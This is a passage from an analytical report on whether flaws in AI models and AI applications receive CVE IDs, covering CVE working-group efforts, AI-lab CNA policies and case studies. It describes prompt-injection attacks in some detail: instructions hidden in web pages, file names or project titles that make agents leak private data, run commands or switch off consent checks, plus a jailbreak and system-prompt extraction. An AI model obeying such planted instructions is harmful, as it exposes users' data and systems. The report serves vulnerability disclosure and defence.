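According to the notes, the survey asked members for their views and for specific cases in which they would assign an ID, but the notes include neither the questions nor any figures. Without the figures, it is unclear whether respondents disagreed about jailbreaks, poor output or something else. If the respondents were mainly members of the group, they had chosen to spend time on this problem and still disagreed, so CNAs with less interest in AI are unlikely to be more consistent.

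The result conflicts less with the Raleigh workshop than it may appear to. People can agree that vulnerabilities in language models deserve IDs and still disagree over nearly every example, because they must first decide whether the example is a vulnerability.

The group responded by working on its vocabulary. It wanted CVE guidance to distinguish models, systems, architecture and parameters (the weights). If one CNA uses "model" for the whole chatbot and another uses it only for the weights, they could easily give different answers about the same flaw.

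It also changed how it planned to announce its conclusions. On January 8 the CVE Board heard that the group was drafting a document on the program's stance, which would guide messages to CNAs once the Board agreed on it. Board members wanted to publish the group's reasoning and get feedback first, so that the formal guidance would not surprise anyone. The second blog post, published on February 18, 2025, was part of this effort. The group sought comments on it from CNAs and other groups working on AI, and had already incorporated suggestions from CWE's AI working group. The Board's minutes for the following day do not describe the post as a policy.

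### The draft playbook

By April 2025 the document had become a playbook. On April 30 the CVE Board heard that the group planned to review a first draft on May 12, along with a proposal to add AI tags to CVE Records. The tags would let people search for AI flaws directly instead of guessing from product names. They would have required a change to the Records' format, so the group arranged to discuss them with the Quality Working Group, which maintains that format.

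Progress was slow. A working draft was circulating for comments in late May, according to the CVE Board, but a few weeks later the group still expected its "first draft" by July 7. It had also compiled a sample of existing AI-related CVEs to share with the CWE group and the people who maintain CVSS. According to the Board's minutes, the Quality Working Group mainly advised improving the guidance on CWE to inform users about AI flaws.

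The CVE Board discussed a draft on October 1, 2025, that was meant to help organizations that release products with AI in them understand when a flaw in such a product should get a CVE ID. The draft concentrated on prompt injection and on model deserialization bugs, which arise when software loads a model file unsafely. According to the Board's minutes, the group emphasized that most issues arise in the applications of AI models and not in the models themselves.

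This could well be true of the reports that CNAs receive, but the minutes contain no numbers or method to support it. The group's sample would not be enough to establish it either, because the sample consisted of flaws that already had CVE IDs, and CNAs had long found flaws in applications much easier to accept. If CNAs had been rejecting model-level flaws, few would be in the sample, however common they were.

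The two chosen examples are also not among the hardest cases, because changes to the code around the model can help with both. A playbook that covered both clearly would help many CNAs, but it would not settle what to do about a jailbreak that works on the model alone.

Board members asked for more precise guidance on how to tell a vulnerability from a weakness or an exploit. Whether a jailbreak qualifies for a CVE ID depends almost entirely on that distinction. A model's tendency to comply with disguised requests could be a weakness, a general type of error that needs no CVE ID. The particular wording that gets the model to comply could be an exploit, which is a means of attack and also needs no ID. A researcher who wants an ID has to show that a particular product has a vulnerability.

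The Board discussed publishing the playbook as a white paper or a blog post but did not settle on a format. Neither would bind CNAs as the rules do. Members broadly supported a related proposal to put case studies on the CVE website, with CNAs contributing examples. Case studies would probably be more useful than another definition, given how mixed the survey results were.

Three weeks later, people from more than 150 organizations attended the program's fall workshop for CNAs. On October 29, the CVE Board heard that attendees had afterwards asked for more depth next time on AI-related vulnerabilities, among other subjects, so the draft playbook had evidently not yet met the demand for guidance.

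### How far the record goes

There is no clear sign that the program published the playbook after that, or that the Board voted on it. The Board's minutes for January 7 and January 21, 2026, mention neither the playbook nor the AI working group. This is only weak evidence that the work had stopped, because neither meeting's agenda included working group updates. The Board had also been reconsidering how the groups should report to it.

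The program's later rules, version 4.2.0, contain no reference to separate guidance on AI. The program also held a large public forum on AI in July 2026 and assigned the follow-up tasks to the Secretariat, individual speakers and the Tactical Working Group. It assigned none to the AI working group.

The group may have kept working in private or shared a draft with CNAs. But a CNA that received a jailbreak report in late 2026 still had to rely on the general rules.

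### Flaws in AI and flaws found by AI

The July forum was about "AI-enabled vulnerability discovery", which is a different subject from the playbook's. A bug that AI finds in a web browser is still a browser bug, and its ID doesn't depend on whether a person or a machine found it. When someone reports a jailbreak, however, the CNA has to decide whether a model's behavior can be a vulnerability at all, even if the person found it without any help from AI.

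The main problem with flaws found by AI is that CNAs have to check far more reports, many of which are wrong. Hiring more staff or building better tools would help with that, but not with deciding whether refusal training is a security policy.

The CVE Program has blurred the distinction between flaws in AI and vulnerability reports written with AI by giving both subjects to its AI working group. The group was supposed to define flaws in AI. In October 2025 the Board discussed a rise in poor or unconfirmed vulnerability reports, some of them written with AI, and sent that topic to the group as well.

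### Why volume took over

CNAs published 46,959 Records in the year before October 2025, according to the CVE Program's *CVE Technical Workshop Meeting Notes 2025* (2025). In 2026 they published more than 67,000 by mid-September, about twice the earlier monthly rate. The number of CNAs rose only from 480 to a little over 530 over roughly the same period, so new members alone probably do not explain the increase.

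The serial numbers in CVE IDs can be higher than the number of Records for the year, because CNAs reserve IDs before they publish anything under them. CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, a page in the vulnerability database of Luxembourg's incident response center, lists CVE-2026-126767, published on November 11. The flaw is a prompt injection in an AI chat assistant, so CNAs were still assigning IDs to flaws in AI applications even as attention moved to volume.

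It is harder to establish how much of the growth is due to AI. At the July forum, Ben Edwards of the security company Empirical Security examined publication figures for individual CNAs and found signs of recent growth, but warned against relying on anecdotes. A bug that AI finds doesn't become a CVE Record until people have checked it and coordinated its disclosure, so a surge in discovery may appear in the records late or only in part. Jerry Gamblin, also of Empirical Security, argued against treating the growth as a catastrophe, since CVE is a naming system and its list is growing partly because more organizations are reporting flaws that nobody would have recorded before.

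### The July 2026 forum

More than 700 people from 70 countries registered for the forum, which took place online on July 30. The organizers wanted to hear where the system was under strain and did not plan to announce a policy. In a live poll, 49% of participants said they took in and validated reports, and 44% said they assigned or published CVEs. Some said they were getting at least ten times as many vulnerability reports as before, and many described duplicates and false positives. Several said that obvious junk was becoming rarer, but that wrong reports now often looked professional, which makes them more work to reject.

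The speakers' remedies also suited ordinary software better than models. Maintainers of open-source projects asked for short reports with proof that the bug is real and, where possible, a patch. Chris Nims of Capital One described using AI to write fixes. People still reviewed them, but about 80% needed no changes. Jailbreaks have no equivalent patch, so that approach does not work for them.

AI flaws came up only in passing. In written answers, some participants listed prompt attacks, data leakage and immature AI libraries among the new risks of adopting AI. Erick Galinkin of NVIDIA cautioned that models used to sort vulnerability reports can be manipulated. For instance, an attacker might hide an instruction in a report so that the model marks the report as harmless, and that weakness would be a flaw in an AI product. But none of the sessions discussed whether such flaws should have CVE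 IDs. When the organizers asked where the program most needed work, participants ranked CNA operations, the format of Records, access to CVE data and how organizations share responsibilities as major areas.

The extra volume of reports could still indirectly affect the handling of model flaws. Daniel Larson of CISA described growing queues at the CNAs of last resort, which must decide on incomplete information and often struggle to identify who is responsible for a product. According to the CVE Program's notes (2026), this is a result of AI-generated reports. Longer queues would also delay researchers who have won disputes over jailbreaks.

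### AI companies as researcher CNAs

The program also designed a pilot for AI companies that find many vulnerabilities. CISA had indicated in April 2026 that AI companies would play a bigger role in CVE. Infosecurity Magazine quoted one supporter who considered Anthropic a natural candidate because it had identified vulnerabilities. This role differs from a supplier's because a researcher CNA assigns IDs to flaws it finds in other people's products.

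The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* sets conditions for a six-month trial, after which the program will review the results and may extend, change or end the trial. A participating company must provide reproducible evidence, and a person must validate each finding. For flaws of medium or high severity, the company must notify the supplier before disclosing them publicly. It should also propose a fix where feasible, unless the maintainer has said not to.

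The strictest conditions limit whose products the AI company may assign CVE IDs for. If the supplier is itself a CNA, the company must not assign the ID. If the product's security policy names another CNA, the company must try to work with that CNA. If the supplier is not a CNA, the company must tell the supplier that it can choose a CNA to assign the ID. The company may assign the ID itself after 72 hours if nobody else has done so.

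Other conditions seem intended to limit the number of IDs. The company should not assign an ID for a bug that attackers could reach only in an unsupported or unrealistic installation. The program suggests questions the company can ask its own model, such as whether an environment that would allow the attack is "guaranteed or even likely". But any flaw that the company discloses publicly and that meets CVE's criteria should get an ID, however minor.

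The pilot's detailed conditions are about coordinating with outside suppliers, and they require the company to identify the affected product by a repository or a download, which a hosted chatbot usually doesn't have. These conditions suggest that the pilot isn't aimed at flaws in AI models, although one sentence in its introduction, which refers to research on "frontier labs' products and applications", might suggest otherwise.

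A flaw can be both in AI and found by AI, as when a company in the pilot uses its model to find a jailbreak in a competitor's chatbot. If the competitor is a CNA for its own products, the company may not assign an ID under the pilot. If the competitor is not a CNA and offers its weights for download, the company could assign one after 72 hours, but only if the jailbreak is a vulnerability under the main rules, which the pilot does not change.

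## Which AI flaws have received CVE IDs?

Most AI flaws with CVE IDs are in the software around a model. CNAs have assigned IDs to flaws in frameworks that load model files unsafely and in assistants that an attacker can trick into leaking data or running commands. Records that name a set of weights as the affected product are hard to find. A few records come fairly close to describing a flaw in a model, including one for a spam filter that attackers could learn to evade and one for a chatbot whose restrictions users could bypass with prompts.

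### How many Records concern AI

*AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* (Maugeri, 2025) used a team of AI agents to classify about 128,000 CVE Records from 2021 to 2025 as non-AI, AI supply chain or adversarial AI. Some agents proposed a class for each Record, and others criticized the proposals. The supply chain class is for traditional vulnerabilities in the software that goes into AI products, and the adversarial class is for attacks on the AI itself. The system then matched the adversarial Records to a NIST taxonomy of attacks on machine learning.

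Roughly 2,000 of the Records, or about 1.57%, concerned AI. Two thirds of those were supply chain flaws, and about 670 were adversarial. Maugeri found that CNAs began disclosing more adversarial flaws in 2024, but that some categories in NIST's taxonomy were still underrepresented.

The abstract gives no error rate for the sorting, which matters a lot when a class is this small. If the agents had misfiled one in 200 of the ordinary Records as adversarial AI, they would have made about 630 such mistakes. Many Records are too brief to show what went wrong, and Maugeri recommends that future work also draw on sources such as full advisories.

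Even if the sorting were perfect, the number of model-level flaws with CVE IDs would probably be much lower than 670. The adversarial class presumably includes prompt injections that make an assistant leak files, because they are attacks on AI, but the supplier can fix them in the application.

Other counts vary widely depending on what counts as an AI CVE. *The AI CVE exploitation evidence story*, a 2026 analysis by the security company Expel, covers more than 1,250 AI-related CVEs from 50 vendors and finds evidence of exploitation for 4.2% of them. Its definition is broad enough to include n8n, a tool for automating office workflows that can also connect to language models. n8n has the most CVEs of the ten products the analysis profiles. The figures are also somewhat rough, since Expel gives LangChain 82 CVEs in one place and 55 in another.

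At the other extreme, Fluency Security's *State of AI Vulnerability 2025* (2025) found four AI-related CVEs for 2024, all prompt injections. It searched the NVD for flaws in AI frameworks and their implementations and left out secondary tools. Four seems too low even by that definition, because Expel lists 2024 IDs for two flaws that aren't prompt injections, one in Ollama, which runs models on a user's own computer, and one in Hugging Face's Transformers, a library for running models.

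Studies mostly trace these flaws to familiar errors. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026) examined 295 GitHub security advisories for packages that work with large language models. The most common weakness was code injection (24 cases), in which a program runs an attacker's text as code. Command injection and unsafe deserialization, which lets a malicious model file run commands, followed with 22 cases each.

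*Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) also found that most vulnerabilities in the software around language models are conventional. It identified 41 in which something the model wrote or interpreted affected what the software did next. In 20 of them, the software ran code or expressions that the model had generated. The 41 were critical more often than conventional vulnerabilities or other vulnerabilities around language models. That makes sense, because anyone who can steer a model can control software that runs whatever the model writes. The error is still in the software that trusted the output, though.

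### Flaws in loading model files

Of these cases, bugs in code that opens model files have the least to do with the weights. One example, CVE-2024-11392, is in the part of Transformers that handles MobileViTV2, a type of image model. It lets an attacker run code on the computer that loads the data. Expel advises users to update to version 4.48.0 or later and to use file formats such as safetensors, which cannot hold commands, for any model from an untrusted source.

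CVE-2026-4538 is a similar bug in PyTorch, a widely used framework for building and running models. According to the aggregator vuln.today, version 2.10.0 unsafely deserializes data in the component that loads pt2 files. Somebody has published a working exploit and reported the bug to the project, but it is unclear whether anyone has fixed it. An attacker must already have some access to the machine, and the severity score is a moderate 5.3.

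The Transformers Record mentions a type of model, but the cause has nothing to do with what any model learned.

### Prompt injections in applications

The remaining cases are less like ordinary bugs because the attack works through a model. The last column of the table is a judgment based on the Records and the suppliers' advisories.

| CVE ID | Affected product | Assigned by | Remedy | Cause in the weights? |
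|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2023-32786 | LangChain, named only in the description | MITRE, October 2023 | Version 0.0.329 | No |
| CVE-2024-3303 | GitLab EE | GitLab, February 2025 | Versions 17.6.5, 17.7.4 and 17.8.2 | Partly at most |
| CVE-2025-32711 ("EchoLeak") | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Microsoft, June 2025 | Official fix, without details | Unclear from the Record |
| CVE-2026-18733 | Amazon Strands Agents Tools | Amazon, August 2026 | Version 0.8.0 | No |
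| CVE-2019-20634 | Proofpoint Email Protection, named only in the description | MITRE, March 2020 | Changes to customers' settings | Partly |
| CVE-2026-4399 | Millie chat | INCIBE, March 2026 | Version 3.6.0, also listed as affected | Largely |

LangChain is an open-source framework for building applications on language models. According to MITRE's *CVE-2023-32786* (2023), prompt injection allowed an attacker to make the service fetch data from any web address. This is dangerous because a company's server can often reach internal systems that an outsider cannot. The attacker could also insert the fetched content into the application's later tasks. LangChain connects applications to other companies' models, so any fix its maintainers made was to code, not model weights.

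The Record's supplier, product and version fields all contain "n/a", so a scanner that relied on them would have nothing to match. Its description lists versions up to 0.0.155 as affected, but Fluid Attacks' *CVE-2023-32786 langchain* (2023), which draws on GitHub's advisory, lists every version before 0.0.329 as vulnerable.

The GitLab case looks much more like curl's password bug. GitLab is a platform where teams store code and track their work in entries called issues, and only some people may read a private issue. An attacker could use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue, according to GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*. A researcher reported this through HackerOne. GitLab reserved the ID in April 2024 and published the Record in February 2025, with three fixed versions that customers could install. The attack required the model to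 follow the attacker's instruction, but GitLab fixed the leak with ordinary software releases.

In July 2026 GitLab assigned another ID, CVE-2026-15077, for a flaw in its AI-assisted code review that could give a logged-in user information from projects they had no permission to see. A GitLab employee found the flaw, and the company could have fixed it without disclosing it, so it evidently treats these leaks like its other vulnerabilities.

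EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, is probably the best-known case. Copilot is an assistant that works with a customer's mail and documents. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) contains Microsoft's one-sentence description, which says only that "AI command injection" lets an unauthorized attacker disclose information over a network. In its severity assessment, Microsoft also indicated that the attacker needs no account and the victim does not have to do anything. The assessment gives the flaw a score of 9.3, or "Critical".

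Microsoft tagged the Record as covering only a hosted service and put a hyphen where the version number would go. The severity data include a code for an official fix, but Microsoft does not explain in the Record whether it added a filter, retrained a model or changed how Copilot handles data. The Record therefore isn't enough to determine whether the cause lay partly in the weights. The ID fits Microsoft's practice, since 2024, of assigning IDs to cloud flaws even when customers have nothing to install.

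Amazon's Strands Agents Tools is a package of tools that developers can give to an AI agent. One tool runs operating system commands and is supposed to ask a person for consent first. A parameter named non_interactive turned off that request, and a prompt could get the model to set it. An attacker who could supply text to the agent could therefore run any command without consent, according to GCVE. The mistake was to let the model control this parameter. Better training might have made the attack fail more often, but the model would still have been able to turn off the consent request.

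Less than three months later, Amazon disclosed a very similar flaw in another tool from the package. This tool reads a computer's environment variables, which often contain passwords and keys. It normally masks these secrets, but a crafted prompt could disable the masking. CIRCL's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* lists the flaw as CVE-2026-115415. Amazon fixed it in version 0.8.6 and told users to replace any credentials the tool could have exposed. The two flaws involve the same kind of mistake, but the CVE rules recommend separate IDs because Amazon could fix one without fixing the other.

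Smaller projects have had even simpler flaws. Vibe-Trading, an AI trading agent, passed commands from its model directly to the operating system without checking them against a list of permitted commands or asking for approval. Anyone who planted instructions in a web page that the agent read could run commands with full control of the machine. In Vikunja, a task manager, a component copied project titles word for word into instructions that a coding agent treated as authoritative, so a colleague could give the agent orders by renaming a project. Both mistakes are easy to see in the code, and both projects have released fixed versions.

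### A spam filter that attackers could copy

CVE-2019-20634 is older than all of these and involves a trained model more directly. Proofpoint Email Protection used a machine learning classifier to score incoming mail for spam, and wrote the scores into the headers, the technical data that accompanies each message. MITRE's *CVE-2019-20634* explains that an attacker could collect many of these scores and use them to train a copy of the classifier. The attacker could then study the copy to learn what gets a good score, and write malicious mail that does.

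*Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023) identified no other CVE entry about a vulnerability in a machine learning model as of September 2022. Such flaws were not necessarily rare. Several participants in the workshop behind the report thought AI vulnerabilities attracted so much attention that companies had strong incentives not to disclose them.

Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) accepted that all versions of the product were affected but doubted that the attack would achieve much. The researchers had modeled an intermediate score, which the product did not use directly to block spam. Most customers also had a newer engine that updated its scoring in real time and separately for each recipient. Proofpoint updated its spam rules every five minutes, so an attacker's copy could soon be out of date.

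The remedies did not change the classifier. The company mainly recommended that customers check that recipients exist before passing on a message, because another mail server might otherwise bounce messages to nonexistent addresses back to the attacker with the scores attached. Customers could also remove the scores from the headers. The cause was partly in the weights, since the classifier had learned patterns that an attacker could imitate, but the remedies addressed only the exposure of the scores, which made the classifier easy to copy.

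The flaw did not fit well into the usual categories. NVD's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020) files it under CWE-697, "Incorrect Comparison", which is a poor description of copying a classifier. A CNA might also refuse an ID for it today, because rule 4.1.6 recommends against counting the ability to bypass an imperfect detection technique as a vulnerability, and a spam filter is such a technique. A researcher's best reply would be that the leaked scores were a specific mistake in how Proofpoint had built the filter.

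### Jailbreaks with a CVE ID

The clearest example of a jailbreak with a CVE ID is CVE-2026-4399, in 1millionbot's chatbot Millie. A user could phrase a question so that, when the model answered "true", it also carried out an instruction hidden in the question. The chatbot would then return prohibited information or do unrelated tasks. The Record labels the flaw prompt injection, but it is a jailbreak because, according to the Record as copied by GCVE, it gets past "containment mechanisms" that the model acquired in training.

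INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, assigned the ID. It named the chatbot as the product, not the underlying model. That model was apparently OpenAI's, since according to the Record, attackers could use up 1millionbot's resources or exploit its OpenAI key. Running up someone else's bill is a more ordinary harm than getting a forbidden answer, which may have made the case easier to accept. But in assessing severity, INCIBE rated the damage to confidentiality as high, even though the description doesn't mention anyone else's data.

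INCIBE lists version 3.6.0 as both the affected version and the one in which 1millionbot fixed the flaw, so a customer with 3.6.0 cannot tell from the Record whether they are safe. The Record also doesn't indicate whether other chatbots built on the same model have the flaw.

A more recent and milder example is CVE-2026-126767, which affects the chat assistant in REMS, OpsTree's product for monitoring computer systems. A logged-in user could get the assistant to reveal its hidden instructions by telling it to ignore its rules. VulnCheck, a security company that is also a CNA, assigned the ID, and the Record lists no fixed version. The direct harm is small, since the hidden instructions mainly help an attacker write better prompt injections. If this counts as a vulnerability, many jailbreaks with worse results arguably should too.

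### Product names that look like models

Searching the Records for model names can be misleading. For example, the security company Tenable assigned CVE-2025-36730 to a flaw in the coding tool Windsurf. The Record mentions SWE-1, a model inside Windsurf, but lists Windsurf itself as the affected product. An attacker could put instructions in a file's name, and Windsurf would add the name to the user's prompt. The Record ties the flaw to SWE-1 but doesn't establish whether other models would also have followed the instructions.

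CVE-2026-123653 covers a flaw in DeepSeek-Reasonix, a coding agent from a developer called esengine and not, despite its name, one of DeepSeek's models. The CVE Record lists the faulty function, the source file and the code change that fixed it. Expel tracks 50 CVEs under "Claude", the name of Anthropic's models, but attributes all of the exposure to the tools that let Claude act on a computer. New versions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, fix the three CVEs that Expel highlights.

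There is no obvious Record for downloadable weights with a planted backdoor either. CNAs do assign IDs for tampered software. For example, CVE-2026-33634, on Expel's list, is for "embedded malicious code" in Trivy, a security scanner. The rules would let a CNA treat tampered weights the same way, so there may be no well-known example because nobody has requested an ID or because no CNA was clearly responsible for the file.

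### Why counts of prompt injection run low

CWE-1427, the CWE entry for prompt injection, is a convenient way to count these flaws. CIRCL listed 29 Records under it on November 17, 2026. GCVE, which takes its Records from the same official list, had 19 on October 15. The total rose by about half in a month, but that is weak evidence of how common the attacks are. VulnCheck assigned four of the six newest Records, so a single busy CNA can change the total considerably.

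Certainly more than 29 prompt injections have CVE IDs. The count leaves out EchoLeak because Microsoft's Record gives it the more general label CWE-74, for injection of any kind. That label has changed, since INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a copy last modified in August 2025, shows CWE-77, for command injection. The official LangChain Record has no CWE label, while Fluid Attacks lists that flaw under CWE-74 and CWE-918, for making a server fetch an address the attacker chooses.

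Another reason is that CWE-1427 dates from 2024, so earlier Records have this label only if CNAs went back and added it. A CNA may also prefer to label a flaw by its result. If an injected instruction leads the software to run an attacker's code, "code injection" is a reasonable label, but a search for CWE-1427 will then miss the Record.

CWE advises CNAs that jailbreaks, and instructions hidden in third-party content, may need a label other than CWE-1427. VulnCheck nevertheless used CWE-1427 for Vibe-Trading, where the instructions come from web pages and documents, and INCIBE used it for the Millie jailbreak. A count of CWE-1427 Records therefore misses some prompt injections and, because CNAs apply the label loosely, includes more than one kind of flaw. Even if the real number were ten times higher, it would be a tiny share of the Records that CNAs publish in a year.

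### What the accepted flaws have in common

In the LangChain, GitLab and Amazon cases, the attacker gained something beyond an unwanted answer, such as the contents of a private issue or control of a computer. The supplier could also prevent this by changing code, even if the model kept making the same mistake. These two features probably explain most of why CNAs have accepted prompt injection so much more readily than jailbreaks. EchoLeak has at least the first feature, and Microsoft says in its CVE Record that it fixed the flaw.

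Proofpoint's spam filter, Millie and REMS fit this description less well. In all three cases, somebody other than the supplier assigned the ID. Suppliers may be stricter because, unlike outside CNAs, they have an obvious reason to avoid a public Record for a behavior they may not be able to remove. But three cases are too few to prove this, and outside CNAs also assign IDs for more conventional flaws, as Tenable did for Windsurf.

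What the refused flaws lack is harder to establish, because a refusal normally leaves no Record. Researchers can't tell from the CVE list whether a CNA rejected a jailbreak or nobody reported it. Proofpoint's objections are easier to trace, because the Record for its spam filter links to the company's response and gives the same low severity score, 3.7, although it has no "disputed" tag.

*Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2025) used keywords and a trained classifier to find 312,868 security-related discussions of AI projects on GitHub and Hugging Face. The discussions included problems with models and data as well as with software. Fewer than 0.1% of them, or at most about 300, had a CVE ID. This suggests that people who use AI products run into many more security problems than the CVE list records. The figure is not a refusal rate, however, since many of the discussions may be questions, duplicates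 or bugs that nobody submitted to a CNA.

A CVE Record for a typical jailbreak of a hosted chatbot could name the affected product. But there is usually no victim whose data the attacker has reached, and no fixed version of the product. INCIBE's decision on Millie suggests that a CNA can choose to assign an ID even without such a victim.

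## How do AI developers use their power to assign CVE IDs?

INCIBE could make that choice because Millie's maker is apparently not a CNA. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft are CNAs, so each decides first whether a flaw in its own products gets a CVE ID. If one of them decides that jailbreaks don't qualify, a researcher who wants a CVE ID for a jailbreak has to appeal to a higher authority in the CVE Program.

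The CVE Program lists each CNA's scope in its public list of partners after a Root and the Secretariat have approved it. The program recommends that suppliers define their scope broadly, such as all of their products. A researcher can use a scope like that to work out whom to ask about a flaw in a chatbot, but not whether a jailbreak counts as one. Those details are in the CNA's own policy on assigning IDs, which it must publish. The policy must not keep the CNA from following the program's rules, but the rules don't require anyone to approve the policy first. OpenAI excluded jailbreaks in this kind of policy.

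### OpenAI's policy, clause by clause

OpenAI (2025) published its CVE assignment policy on November 20, 2025. The policy covers technical security vulnerabilities that could reasonably compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of OpenAI's systems, the software it distributes, or data. This is close to the first half of CVE's definition of a vulnerability, but the policy has no equivalent of the second half, which covers violations of an explicit or implicit security policy. A jailbreak is more likely to meet the second half than the first.

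The policy also covers only flaws found outside OpenAI's standard internal security processes. If an employee finds a flaw in routine testing, OpenAI has not committed to giving it an ID, even if customers have to install an update. It may still assign one, as GitLab did for the leak that its employee found.

OpenAI excludes "AI model safety vulnerabilities", which it describes as involving behavior or content, and asks people to report them through dedicated channels. Its examples are jailbreaks, hallucinations and policy bypasses, which have little in common. A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact, usually without any attacker. A jailbreak always involves someone trying to get past a limit. "Policy bypass" is vague and could include getting past a rule that stops an assistant from sending out private files.

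OpenAI's policy does not mention prompt injection or planted backdoors. An injected instruction that leaks a customer's mail harms confidentiality, so it fits the policy's opening description, but it is also a problem of model behavior. OpenAI probably means to sort reports by the harm they describe, which would make the leak a security matter. OpenAI also offers some models as downloadable weights, and it is unclear whether it would treat a backdoor planted in those weights as a flaw in software it distributes or as a problem of model behavior.

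OpenAI calls the excluded flaws "vulnerabilities," which is slightly odd. Under the CVE rules, other CNAs should agree when a supplier determines that its product has a vulnerability, so a researcher could cite OpenAI's own policy against it. That argument would probably fail, because CVE covers cybersecurity vulnerabilities and OpenAI has labeled these as safety ones.

The clause on hosted services is less absolute. OpenAI will "generally" assign IDs for flaws in software it distributes and will "generally" not reserve them for server-side issues. CNAs may not refuse an ID solely because a flaw involves AI or cloud technology, so a flat refusal to cover anything on OpenAI's servers would be hard to defend. The word "generally" allows exceptions, which probably keeps the policy within the rules.

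Finally, OpenAI requires a flaw to be exploitable and an important security issue, but it does not define "important". It will not assign IDs for misconfigurations, informational findings or defense-in-depth fixes, which strengthen a backup safeguard. MITRE describes this kind of threshold, or "bug bar", as a common source of disputes.

A flaw in Atlas, OpenAI's web browser, is an example of the kind that does get an ID. According to the National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2026-11326 Detail* (2026), Atlas gave web pages on any openai.com address access to privileged browser functions. OpenAI's forum, which had such an address, also had a hole that let an attacker run a script on its pages. The attacker could combine the two to see a user's browsing history and open or close tabs. OpenAI narrowed the access in a new version and told users to upgrade. The flaw did not involve the model,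 and the Record is for the browser, which runs on customers' computers. The Record mentions the hole in the forum, on OpenAI's side, only as a way to exploit the browser.

### What this leaves uncovered

Most people use OpenAI's models through ChatGPT and other services on its servers, so the server-side clause may keep more security flaws out of CVE than the jailbreak clause does.

In late 2025 the security company Tenable described seven vulnerabilities and attack techniques in ChatGPT, some of which OpenAI has since addressed, according to The Hacker News. In one of them, an attacker adds instructions to a web page and waits for a user to ask ChatGPT to summarize it. The user is the victim rather than the attacker, so this is not a jailbreak in the usual sense. If the attack exposed the user's data, it would be a security flaw even by OpenAI's definition, but OpenAI's policy is generally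 not to assign IDs to flaws in hosted services. Microsoft did assign one to EchoLeak, a similar attack on its hosted Copilot. Whether a prompt injection gets into CVE therefore depends partly on which company's assistant it affects.

Outsiders could once fill this gap. In July 2025 Google assigned an ID to a flaw in Operator, OpenAI's hosted agent for using websites. A malicious site could fill the screen with a fake browser window and capture the password that a user typed into it. A distraction such as a cookie banner hid the notice that the site had gone full screen. The CVE Program's *CVE-2025-7021* (2025) lists the affected version as "SaaS", meaning software that runs on the supplier's servers. The Record lacks the tag that the rules require for hosted services, but it does identify the flaw.

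OpenAI was presumably not yet a CNA at that point. If somebody found a similar flaw today, Google would have to let OpenAI decide first whether to assign an ID, and OpenAI usually declines to assign one for server-side issues. A Root could overrule OpenAI if the flaw was public, but getting the ID would take more work than it did in 2025.

### Cloud flaws that need no action from customers

OpenAI's treatment of server-side issues used to be normal among cloud companies, which told customers about a flaw only if the customers had to act. In June 2024, Microsoft's *Toward greater transparency* announced that the company would start issuing CVE IDs for critical flaws in its cloud services whether or not customers had to act.

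Microsoft pointed to the new CVE rules, under which the potential for significant harm is enough to assign an ID, even if nobody outside the company has to act. It also argued that companies learn from each other's flaws when they can read about them. Microsoft accepted that some customers would not want to spend time on flaws they couldn't fix, so it added a column to its security guide that lets them filter these out. Filtering seems a better way to reduce noise than withholding the IDs.

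Google Cloud made the same commitment for its own critical flaws later that year. Kovacs, in *Google Cloud to Assign CVEs to Critical Vulnerabilities*, reports that Amazon Web Services was also issuing IDs for flaws in its cloud products. The practice has continued, and Security Point Break (2026) describes eight critical flaws in Microsoft's cloud services that received IDs in May 2026. None required customers to do anything, and none was known to have been exploited. Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* include CVE-2026-14934, a missing permission check in BigQuery and two other data services that could have let a logged-in attacker take over another customer's code repository. Google fixed the flaw on its own servers.

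Customers with nothing to install may still want to know that strangers could have read their data before the fix, so they can check their logs or change their passwords.

But these decisions are a narrower precedent for hosted AI products than they seem. Microsoft and Google promised IDs only for critical flaws, and a jailbreak that produces forbidden text but exposes nobody's data might not qualify. Google could also report that it had fixed the permission check everywhere, whereas a developer that has just trained its model to resist one jailbreak usually can't claim a complete fix. The cloud IDs are a precedent for flaws that require no action from customers, but not for flaws that the supplier can only reduce.

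### How the developers compare

Anthropic became a CNA on July 28, 2026. *Anthropic's CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery* (Callahan, 2026) mostly discusses the thousands of bugs that Anthropic's models have found in other companies' software. But the scope Callahan reports is ordinary for a supplier, covering software, services and open-source projects that Anthropic develops, maintains or distributes. "Services" should include the hosted versions of Claude.

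Anthropic's products had CVE IDs before that. In August 2026, Radical Notion's *Anthropic Vulnerabilities*, a page that collects CVE data, listed 39, including one for a flaw that attackers are known to have used. Given the dates, other CNAs probably assigned most of them.

The table compares what five companies have committed to or done. EchoLeak and the Amazon flaws are the cases from the CVE list discussed earlier.

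| Company | Basis | Flaws in hosted services | Jailbreaks and prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Assignment policy, November 2025 | Generally no ID | Excludes jailbreaks and does not mention prompt injection |
| Anthropic | CNA scope, July 2026 | Services are in scope | Scope mentions neither |
| Google | Cloud announcement, 2024 | ID if critical | Announcement concerns severity, not type of attack |
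| Microsoft | Cloud announcement, 2024 | ID if critical | Announcement mentions neither, but EchoLeak has an ID |
| Amazon | Past assignments | Some have IDs | Two prompt injections in Strands Agents Tools have IDs |

Anthropic's scope doesn't mention jailbreaks, but Anthropic could reject every jailbreak report without changing that scope, on the ground that imperfect refusals are not vulnerabilities. The practical difference is that OpenAI has announced in advance how it will treat such reports.

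The server-side clause would also be of little use to a developer that mainly releases weights for others to run, as Meta has with its Llama models. Such a developer would have to rely entirely on the argument that a jailbreak is not a security vulnerability.

Microsoft, like OpenAI, seems to treat model safety as a separate subject. Its security site has a page of "AI Safety Acknowledgements" next to its acknowledgments for security researchers and for people who report flaws in online services. The page doesn't show whether any of the safety reports received a CVE ID.

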